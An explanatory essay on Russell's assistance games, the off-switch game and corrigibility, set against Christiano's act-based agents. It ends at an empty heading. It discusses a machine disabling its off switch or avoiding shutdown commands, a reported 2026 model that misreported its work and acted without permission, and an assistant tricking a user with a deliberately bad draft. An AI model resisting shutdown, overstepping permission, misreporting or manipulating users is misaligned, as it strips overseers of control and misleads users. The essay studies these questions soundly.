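# Stuart Russell's assistance games: machines that serve people's preferences over their whole future

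## Russell's proposal: serve what people want from their whole future

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine whose job is to help a person, when only the person knows what would count as help. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, then all at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It formalizes a broader proposal that Russell, a computer scientist and co-founder of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), presented to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that machines should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. By "preferences" he means a person's ranking of entire futures, which covers much more than their current request. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has defended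 the narrower aim of an AI that tries to do what its user wants it to do now.

### The standard model

The proposal begins with a criticism of how AI researchers define success. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual approach the "standard model". People write down an objective, which is a precise statement of what counts as doing well, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner, for example, minimizes travel time, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial, error and numerical reward, maximizes the total reward it can expect. Similarly, control engineers minimize costs and economists maximize welfare.

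A written objective does no harm in Go, where the rules define winning. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's argument that outside such artificial settings, nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat and give each its proper weight. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and daughter did too. Russell remarks that in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two. A capable machine will pursue a flawed objective very effectively. Russell also expects it to gather resources and block interference, since both help with almost any objective.

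Russell uses social media as an everyday example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He argues that algorithms built to maximize clicks will learn to change users so that their clicks are easier to predict, whereas people hoped for better recommendations.

### Utility, expected value and evidence

Russell's alternative uses a few ideas from decision theory. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to someone. The expected value of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a machine books travel for Ana. A flight has an 80% chance of arriving on time, which is worth 10 to her, and a 20% chance of being cancelled, which is worth 0. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The train is slow but certain to arrive, and is worth 7 to her. The machine should book the flight because its expected value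 is higher.

The numbers come from choices among gambles. If Ana is indifferent between the train and a gamble with a 70% chance of the on-time flight and a 30% chance of cancellation, the train sits seven tenths of the way up her scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Another is completeness, which means that, given any two options, a person must either prefer one or find them equally good.

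Now suppose the machine is unsure whether Ana is afraid of flying. If she is, the flight is worth only 2 instead of 8. The machine starts with a prior, its probability before it sees any evidence, of 50% for each possibility. The flight then averages 5, so the machine chooses the train. Then it learns that Ana flew last month although a train was running. Suppose 90% of people who don't mind flying would have done so, and 10% of people who fear it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ana doesn't mind flying rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The flight now averages 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, so the machine switches to the flight.

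Russell grants that a machine can average over its uncertainty and treat the average as a fixed objective when no further evidence can arrive. This fails when the machine can learn more. In the earlier example with the 50% prior, averaging leads the machine to book the train, for a value of 7. If it can ask Ana first, then half the time it books a flight worth 8 and half the time a train worth 7, for an expected value of 7.5. Asking raises the expected value by half a point, but a machine that treated the average as its settled objective would have no reason to ask.

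### The three principles

*Human Compatible* sums up the new model in three principles. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The standard model does not require the objective to be good for anybody, as Russell points out in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. The first principle therefore needs stating, even though it can sound obvious. It also makes some other rules redundant, such as Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell's machine already has reason to stay in working order, but only to the extent that doing so benefits people.

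Safety comes mainly from the second principle. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to change its plan when a person shouts "stop", but one that is uncertain can treat the shout as evidence that the plan is wrong. How far this reasoning applies to letting people switch the machine off depends on the formal game.

Under the third principle, the machine learns what people want from how they behave. This kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and Russell notes that people do it constantly. In the interview he describes watching someone press buttons at a cash machine and take the money. They seem to want cash, but then they step back and do the whole thing again, a camera comes into view, and it turns out that they are acting in a film. Russell defines behaviour broadly, to include commands, requests, permissions and inaction, as well as the artifacts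 and social structures that people have built.

Russell would have machines learn a separate predictive model for each person on Earth. He does not propose loading a moral code into them, though critics often read him that way. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints a passage from Russell's book in which Russell calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid, because values are so hard to get right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He prefers the word "preferences" because it covers "anything from pizza to paradise" without suggesting a theory of ethics.

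### Preferences among complete futures

To explain what he means by preference, Russell asks readers on page 173 of the book to imagine two films, each showing in full a life they might lead from now on, and to choose which life they would want. On the same page he writes that preferences cover "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future" (quoted in Li 2021, *Free Will and Machines*). By 2022 he had a more technical phrase, "preferences among lotteries over complete futures".

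The preferences cover complete futures because people care about things that no single request mentions, including what happens to their children or their town after they die. They also cover lotteries over those futures because no action guarantees a particular future. A machine always chooses among gambles, so it needs information about how strongly Ana prefers one future to another, as well as which she prefers.

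Suppose Ana keeps asking a household machine to do everything for her, including the cooking, the bills and the difficult phone calls, but she also does not want to become helpless. To use invented numbers, say she makes a thousand requests, each favour is worth 1 to her, and losing the ability to run her own life is worth −3,000. A machine that scores each request separately agrees to all of them and leaves her with a future worth −2,000. A machine that compares whole futures may find that granting 700 requests and refusing 300 keeps her able to run her own life, for a total of 700. So it sometimes declines to help, based on her own preferences.

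This is also Russell's reply to people who fear that such machines would take away human autonomy. He told 80,000 Hours that people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so the first principle already covers autonomy, and a properly designed machine would intervene only as far as it could while preserving it. The machine would sometimes decline to tie your shoelaces, as parents eventually do with a child. Russell worries more that people won't stick to the design. Because exertion is tiring, he suspects we will build machines that help us a little more than is good for us in the long run. He illustrates where that leads with E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine looks after everyone and hardly anyone does anything purposeful.

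The reply is sound up to a point. If Ana values her independence, a machine that erodes it has failed her by the first principle. But the shoelace comparison assumes a parent who knows better than the child, and an adult who asks for help with the bills hasn't asked anyone to act as a parent. A thousand requests for help also look like evidence of a preference for help. Li argues in a student essay that a machine learning from the behaviour of a drug addict who wishes not to want the drug will conclude that it should supply more. This overlooks that behaviour, in Russell's broad sense, includes telling a friend that you want to quit. Still, the machine has to decide how much weight to give one such remark against years of use, and the three principles do not settle that. It needs a theory of how people's actions depart from their preferences. Russell accepts this, and points out that a machine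 that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that a losing chess player preferred to lose.

### Nobody can watch the films

A more basic objection to the films is that no one could watch them all. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of the book, argues that so many lives are open to one person that neither the person nor any computer we can foresee could compare them all in detail. Somebody must decide which details to leave out, and it is unclear where to begin.

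Russell has a fair answer to this. In the passage that Gardels reprints, he asks machines to predict which life each person *would* prefer, while treating the predictions as "highly uncertain and incomplete". Preference in this sense is an idealization tied to the choices people make or would make, including choices they will never face, and the machine only estimates it. Ana may have a definite preference between two lives without knowing what it is, just as she may have a blood type without knowing it. Researchers have extended assistance games to humans who do not know their own preferences.

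The answer is weaker if the person has no preference to discover. At twenty, Ana compares life as a violinist in Vienna with life as a village doctor. She finds neither better, but they aren't equally good either, because then a slightly nicer flat in Vienna would make her prefer Vienna, and it doesn't. The two lives are incomparable to her, so her preferences violate completeness, and without that condition the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no longer gives a single utility function for the machine to estimate.

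Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that problems arise in an assistance game when the machine assumes a person can rank all the options but the person finds some of them incomparable. Someone who must choose between incomparable options may pick at random, and may choose differently when offered the same pair again. The machine then treats the reversal as irrational. This affects safety as well as accuracy, because a machine has less incentive to defer to a person if it is too sure what they want and takes them to be irrational. The researchers note that companies commonly train language models on forced choices of this kind, in which an annotator must say which of two answers is better and cannot report that they are incomparable. They propose dropping the assumption that people can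 rank every pair of options.

The appeal to hypothetical choice no longer helps here, because if Ana would pick Vienna after one showing of the films and the village after another, there is no single fact about what she would choose for the machine to predict. Russell uses "incomplete" to describe the machine's predictions, whereas Benavoli and colleagues are describing the preferences themselves. Others share Russell's difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists four theses about preference and rationality, including that rational agency means maximizing expected utility, and finds that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

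This is probably a smaller problem for Russell's proposal than it first appears. A machine could use several utility functions for Ana, count one future as better than another only when all of them agree, and leave the choice to her when they disagree. It would have less guidance, mostly about careers, families and places to live, but she would expect to decide those things for herself anyway. The disasters that motivate Russell are easier to judge, because hardly anyone is torn between an ordinary good life and human extinction.

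### Russell's view in 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of two regressions. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. The Associated Press story published by NPR as *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, while other outlets called it a cancellation.

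"I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision the following week in The Information's interview *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The second regression is close to his subject. The kind of machine he proposes would decide whether to ask permission by a calculation like the one about Ana's train. Asking is worthwhile when the machine is unsure and the answer could change what it does. The episode illustrates the problem but doesn't test his solution.

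According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell now regrets the term "value alignment" (the Ukrainian has "alignment of goals"), which he first used in 2014. He says people take it to mean that the only solution is to build machines that match us perfectly and know exactly what we want, which he considers unachievable. He also rejects the idea of alignment as a one-time procedure after which people can leave the system to run by itself.

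Russell said much the same as the interview's headline in 2019, when he warned against trying to put the right values into machines, so the headline doesn't mean he has given up. His second principle calls for machines that never know exactly what we want. He wants governments to require certification before a model reaches the market, as they do for passenger aircraft, and he prefers this to the slowdown in AI development that Anthropic's leaders have proposed. Certifiers would need a standard to apply. In 2022 Russell hoped that researchers would first agree on design templates for provably beneficial AI, so that policy-makers had something concrete to regulate by, and he offers the assistance game as the framework for those templates.

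## How an assistance game works, and when the machine defers

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an assistance game by these parts:

- a set of world states, with the probability of each next state given what both players do
- a set of actions for the human and another for the machine
- a reward parameter θ, which encodes what the human wants and which only the human sees
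- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount at each step, depending on the state, their two actions and θ
- a prior over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less

At each step, both players see the state, act, receive the reward and see what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal pair of policies has the highest expected total reward. Because that total is a sum over steps, the game can represent preferences over a whole future only if the state records enough history. For instance, to represent Ana's wish not to become helpless, the state must track how much she can still do for herself.

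In plain IRL, the machine only watches the person and looks for a reward function that would make their behaviour optimal, or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two faults with this. First, a machine that watched Ana every morning and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself, so they give it the fixed aim of maximizing her reward instead. Second, IRL assumes that she acts as if the machine weren't there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. She would teach the machine more by showing it where the spare coffee is, and it would learn more by asking what the steam button does. In an assistance game, both have reason to do these things because both gain when the machine learns θ.

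Games in which players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state, because θ is the only private information. An optimal machine therefore needs only the current state and its belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each possible value, and not the history of the game. The proof assumes that the two players can agree on their policies beforehand, though the researchers concede that nobody can program the human.

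### A small sacrifice that teaches

In one worked example, a human and a machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the machine starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

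Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. The greedy choice is two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. A machine that expects greedy choices learns only that θ is below 0.5. It will get no more evidence, so it does best to act on the average of the remaining possible values, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. Together they make 92 staples, worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.92 to her.

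If she makes one of each instead, the machine concludes that θ is 0.5, since a greedy human would do that only when indifferent. It makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. She loses 0.02 on her own move but gains 4.1 on the machine's.

She should therefore make two staples only when 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, or when θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). By symmetry, she should make two paperclips only when θ is above 51/92. A machine that expects this will infer from "one of each" that θ lies between those two values. The average of θ over that range is still 0.5, so making 50 of each is still the machine's best reply, and each policy is the best reply to the other. The two policies also lose very little compared with a machine given θ, which would switch from 90 staples to 50 of each at 4/9, or about 0.444.

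Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated games in which a human steered a robot around a grid for the first half and the robot acted alone for the second. They ran these with 500 randomly sampled values of the reward parameters θ. Demonstrations designed to teach did better than expert demonstrations on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ.

A machine that doesn't expect to be taught may also be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns building one of two four-block shapes, starting from a stack of two. The shape the human wants needs a block beside the stack. For the other shape, a block beside the stack and a block on top are equally good. A robot using plain IRL therefore assumes she is twice as likely to place a block beside the stack if she wants her shape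 as if she wants the other. If the robot gave her shape a probability of b beforehand, it gives it 2b/(1 + b) after she places a block there. A starting probability of 30% rises only to 46%, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Whenever b starts below one third, she can't prevent this.

Lazarski and Fisac's own robot assumes that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have made that clear by building upwards, so when she places a block beside the stack, the robot can tell which shape she wants, whatever it believed before. This works in games where a single action can distinguish all the goals.

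### The off switch

The best-known result about deference comes from a smaller game, introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Suppose a machine has found Ana a flat. It can sign the lease without asking, propose the lease and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, Ana can let it sign or switch it off. Signing is worth U to her and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

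Signing at once is worth E[U], the expected value of U. If the machine waits and Ana is rational, she lets it sign when U is positive and switches it off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. The machine therefore never does worse by waiting than by signing at once or switching itself off, and it does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. Benavoli and colleagues, who also model shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, include a requirement that the machine gain nothing by switching itself off.

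Suppose U is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Signing at once is then worth 10 on average. If the machine waits, there is a 60% chance that the lease is good, with an average value of 30, and otherwise Ana stops the machine. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

Ana may misjudge the lease with probability ε, blocking a good one or allowing a bad one. If she always erred, the average outcome would be 0.4 × (−20) = −8, so waiting is worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε. This is more than the 10 from signing only if ε is below about 31%. If U instead lies between 5 and 15, the machine knows that the lease is good. Signing is again worth 10, but waiting is worth 10(1 − ε), so any chance of error makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

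They also use a milder model of human error, in which the person errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is σ² × (the average rate at which her chance of giving permission rises with U) − |μ| × (the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

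Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants reduces the value it produces for the human, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

### After the machine has learned

As the machine learns more about Ana, its range for U narrows and it has less reason to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". He adds an option that the off-switch game leaves out. The machine can prevent Ana from switching it off, study her until it knows what she wants, and then act on that.

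In the lease example, suppose the machine can learn U this way without losing any value. It then signs only good leases, which is worth 18. Waiting for an infallible Ana is worth the same, but if she errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 16.7 and the machine prefers to bypass her. Yudkowsky adds that a machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap. In their model, the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about U, and they say other sources could give the machine a reason to disable the switch, learn and then decide.

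Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in an exchange that Scott Alexander published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a prior probability of zero. Even if the prior left out the exact truth, he said, an objective that secured people 99.9% of the possible value would probably serve them far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop deferring before it is certain, once it expects that gathering more evidence would lose more value than it would gain. He also expects any learning rule that people can currently state to settle on an objective far from what they value.

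Yudkowsky seems right about the incentive, since the off-switch theorem gives the machine a reason to defer only while it needs Ana's judgement. If the machine has learned correctly, though, she gets the right flat and loses only her control over the decision. The dispute is therefore about whether the prior and the model of human behaviour are good enough. Russell's 99.9% doesn't settle that, because it describes how good the outcome is, and a nearly correct objective may not lead to a nearly ideal outcome, as in the case of Midas, whose objective left out very little but led to disaster.

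### When obeying is a mistake

Machines that always obey would never stop deferring, but they would also carry out mistaken orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a machine that receives orders, infers the person's preferences from them and then decides whether to comply. They prove that the best such machine obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it can serve the person's preferences better by sometimes refusing, as a self-driving car should when a child accidentally turns on manual mode. The more often people err, the greater the eventual advantage of such a machine over one that always obeys.

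This holds when the machine has a correct model. Milli and colleagues also simulated machines whose models left out some features people cared about. These machines disobeyed too much and could do worse than a blindly obedient machine. If Ana rejects a flat because of the noise and the machine's model doesn't include noise, the machine will treat her refusal as a mistake. Machines whose models had unnecessary features obeyed more than they needed to but still outperformed blind obedience, so the researchers recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the machine obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether it would have chosen the same actions based on its own estimate of the person's preferences. If its choices would often have differed, it keeps obeying.

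The test doesn't catch every error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a machine that can't tell a better action from a worse one and gives both the same name. Because the human seems to order the action with that name every time, the machine concludes that its model is perfect and then performs the worse action forever, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the better action.

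Carey's main example is a programming error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with both values of θ equally likely. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 54 when θ = 1. The faulty machine then prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so no order can change its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, and no play of the game can yield more than 2. Adding a shutdown button makes no difference, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it.

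A shutdown command that overrides the machine's calculations does help. The human orders the safe action and shuts the machine down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty version will avoid situations in which the human can give the command, if it can. Carey therefore wants a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it.

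This is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty about θ alone for safety. An off switch is meant for cases where the designers made a mistake, but the off-switch theorem assumes that they got the prior and the reward function right. The objection doesn't rule out using both safeguards, and Carey thinks machines with such a module could fit within the assistance-game framework.

### What the machine knows and the human doesn't

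The off-switch game also assumes that Ana knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example a user wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it pays as follows:

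| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2. The pair's average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. So under the best policy, the machine acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

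Here the machine could tell her which code it has. She would then run only compatible code, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the machine can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to the human. But in some games, giving the human more information, or letting the players exchange limited messages, makes the machine defer less under the best policy. An advanced system may observe far more than anyone could take in, so full disclosure will often be impossible.

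Bypassing the user is good for her in this example because the machine's payoffs are correct. With Carey's sign error, bypassing her would remove her chance to catch the mistake. One response is to build deference into the objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities, including one that concerns whether the off switch still works, guarantees corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. However, Russell's first principle requires that the machine's only objective be to satisfy human preferences, and this design adds others.

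### Can anyone solve these games?

Even after the reduction to a POMDP, the planning problem was very large, because a planner had to consider every way of matching human actions to possible values of θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a human and a machine cooking together. Each adds bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing at every step, and only the human knows whether they are making a sandwich or soup. With two recipes, the planner has 4² × 4 = 64 combinations to consider at each step. With ten, it has over four million. Malik and colleagues noticed that a plan for the machine already specifies its response to each human action, so the planner can calculate the human's best action directly and consider only the machine's four actions. Their method also works for humans who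 make mistakes, provided the planner has a model of those mistakes.

Assistance games were limited to about ten possible goals until Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. The human sees a blueprint and the assistant doesn't. Each correct placement or removal gives both players 1 point, and each incorrect one takes 1 away. Standard reinforcement learning failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the human from building.

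AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero to plan with those predictions. Training required a simulated human that behaved like a real one, and the best simulation combined planning with imitation of recorded players.

In simulation, the human needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate human experts, much as companies fine-tune language models, built 3% and saved only about four actions. Real participants then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were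 impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

This is good evidence that uncertainty about a goal can make an assistant more useful. It is weak evidence about shutdown, which the study didn't test, and about preferences that nobody could draw as a blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant has completed it. The assistant would then have reason to ask questions, and less reason to fool the user. But it would be uncertain only about which task description applied, and the descriptions could leave out things that people care about.

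*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for repeated games. In each round the human sees the current preference, θ, and acts, the assistant responds to that action, and both receive the reward. The preference may differ between rounds, as long as nothing in the game influences it. In the long run the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Over T rounds the total shortfall from that 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players share a code in advance, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of T.

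Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This limit applies to the worst case, and some games are easier. Lazarski and Fisac solve their games exactly, over every step, because the human's goal becomes clear within a single step.

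The guarantee is also hard to use because it covers a pair of algorithms, and the human has to follow one of them. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of possible preferences, which is efficient in theory but far too slow for 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee, but it can handle that many blueprints because it predicts the blueprint one block at a time.

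## Christiano's alternative: serve what the user wants the AI to do now

To play an assistance game well, a machine has to estimate what a person wants from their whole future. In the 2010s, Paul Christiano looked for a design that would require the machine to estimate less. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and now heads the Alignment Research Center.

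Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two meanings of an AI that "learns what I want". An ambitious system, the kind Russell proposes, learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing their goals after they die, and over months or years its subgoals might be quite different from theirs. A narrow system learns what the person is trying to do at the moment, such as get an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes that the person would recognize as mistakes, but it doesn't replace their plans with better ones.

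Narrow value learning is one way to build what Christiano calls an act-based agent, an AI that serves its user's short-term preferences about what it should do next. Such an AI could also predict which action the user would most approve of or would tell it to take.

Christiano uses chess to show how many preferences lie between narrow and broad. A player choosing a move may have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (keeping the bishop), the game (winning), what follows from winning (respect for the player's research team) and life in general (that it be fulfilling). A machine that served the preference for a fulfilling life might throw the game if losing would cure the player of an obsession with chess, which a machine that served the preference about the move would never consider. Christiano says he doesn't know exactly which differences along this range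 matter, or where errors become dangerous.

### Why a rough model might be enough

Christiano's main argument is that his approach still works if the AI slightly misunderstands what people want. Even a very crude model of people predicts that the user doesn't want the AI to kill them or lie to them. He pictures the right interpretation of the user's preferences as the centre of a wide crater. An AI that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate them, and over time this brings it closer to the centre.

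In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano applies the same reasoning to the off switch, writing that an act-based agent turns off "because that's what the overseer prefers". In the off-switch game, by contrast, the machine waits only while it still needs the human's judgement. An act-based agent could be certain that Ana's lease is good and still stop, if it predicts that she wants it to stop when she says so.

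He also expects small errors to shrink when AI systems design their successors. An AI with a slightly distorted copy of Ana's values would normally pass the distortion on. But if an AI wants to serve Ana's preferences and knows that its understanding of them is rough, it has reason to build a successor that understands them better, because Ana would want that.

The drawback, Christiano writes, is that act-based agents "only have as much foresight as the user". Such an AI can act wisely only if the user is wise and roughly its intellectual peer. Christiano thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, because the user can take days over a decision that the AI makes in seconds, delegate to people they trust, and get help from other act-based agents. His plan for helping users keep up with their AIs is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). A person working with AI assistants makes better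 judgements than they could alone. Researchers train a new AI on those judgements, the person gets the new AI as an assistant, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano meant the arrangement to be temporary. It should last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it is today and has made all current thinking about AI obsolete.

### What "short-term" means

In the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his plans, pressed him on whether an AI that serves short-term preferences would just grant passing wishes. Christiano said he meant something more like making the user money while keeping the user in control of the company, not following an instruction to start a car company because car companies are said to be profitable. Dai replied that in earlier writings Christiano had seemed to mean something as narrow as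 the car company instruction, or narrower. Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" very narrowly when arguing that his AI would be safe, and much more broadly when arguing that it could compete with other AIs.

Christiano answered by distinguishing what people say or approve when asked (preferences-as-elicited) from roughly what they would want after thinking long and well (preferences-on-reflection). He meant the second kind. A user often can't tell whether they are in control of a situation, so their wish to stay in control makes little sense as a preference-as-elicited.

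Another commenter, Issa Rice, listed six ways in which a preference could be short or long. Christiano agreed that he meant "short" in two of these ways, with the preference being about the near future and about the AI's next action. The amount of reflection is a separate matter, and he wants a lot of it. Abram Demski, a researcher in the same discussion, worried that such an AI would feed people sweets, since on reflection they like the taste. Christiano replied that he ranks what happens in the near future partly by its later consequences, so the harm done by the sweets counts.

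Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019) defines an act-based agent as one based on short-term preferences-on-reflection. A commenter there illustrates the term with AlphaZero. The program's long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the next move its neural network initially suggests, and its short-term preference-on-reflection is the next move it would choose after a very long search.

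### One essay, two assistants

Suppose a student, Ben, asks an assistant to write a history essay that is due tomorrow. An assistant built on Russell's principles compares Ben's possible futures. The course may be a formality to him, in which case, to use invented numbers, a finished essay is worth 10 and coaching is worth 4. Or he may want to become a historian, in which case a finished essay is worth −20, because he misses the practice, and coaching is worth 15. Asking Ben subtracts 1 from the value of whatever the assistant then does, but if he answers honestly, the assistant learns which case is true.

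If the assistant gives the first possibility a probability of p, its options are worth:

- writing the essay: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- coaching: 4p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 11p
- asking first: 10p + 15(1 − p) − 1 = 14 − 5p

Asking is best whenever p is between about 17% and 97%.

An act-based assistant compares the things it could do next, such as sending an essay, sending an outline or asking what the essay is for. It predicts how Ben would rate each one after careful thought. His ambitions still matter, because he would consider them in his ratings. If the assistant can't tell whether he would prefer the essay or the outline, he would probably want it to ask. So in ordinary cases both assistants ask, and for similar reasons.

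Now Ben replies that he does want to be a historian, but he is exhausted and wants the essay anyway. The first assistant declines and offers coaching, unless Ben's insistence shows that the assistant's numbers are wrong. An assistant that served preferences-as-elicited would write the essay. One that served preferences-on-reflection might write it too, because Ben might agree that coaching would do him more good and still want an assistant that follows his decision once he has heard its objection. If he wouldn't want that, this act-based assistant would also decline.

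The two designs differ more clearly when the assistant could trick the user. Suppose Ben refuses coaching, but the first assistant could provoke him into writing his own essay by sending a deliberately bad draft. The practice is worth 12 to him and being tricked is worth −5, so the trick is worth 7 in total, compared with 0 for doing nothing and −20 for sending a good essay. The first assistant therefore sends the bad draft. The act-based assistant predicts what Ben would say if he understood what it was about to do, and he would almost certainly object. Russell could reply that if Ben minds being tricked that much, the penalty should be larger than 5. That is true, but then Ben's protection from being tricked depends on the assistant getting that number right.

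### What θ should stand for

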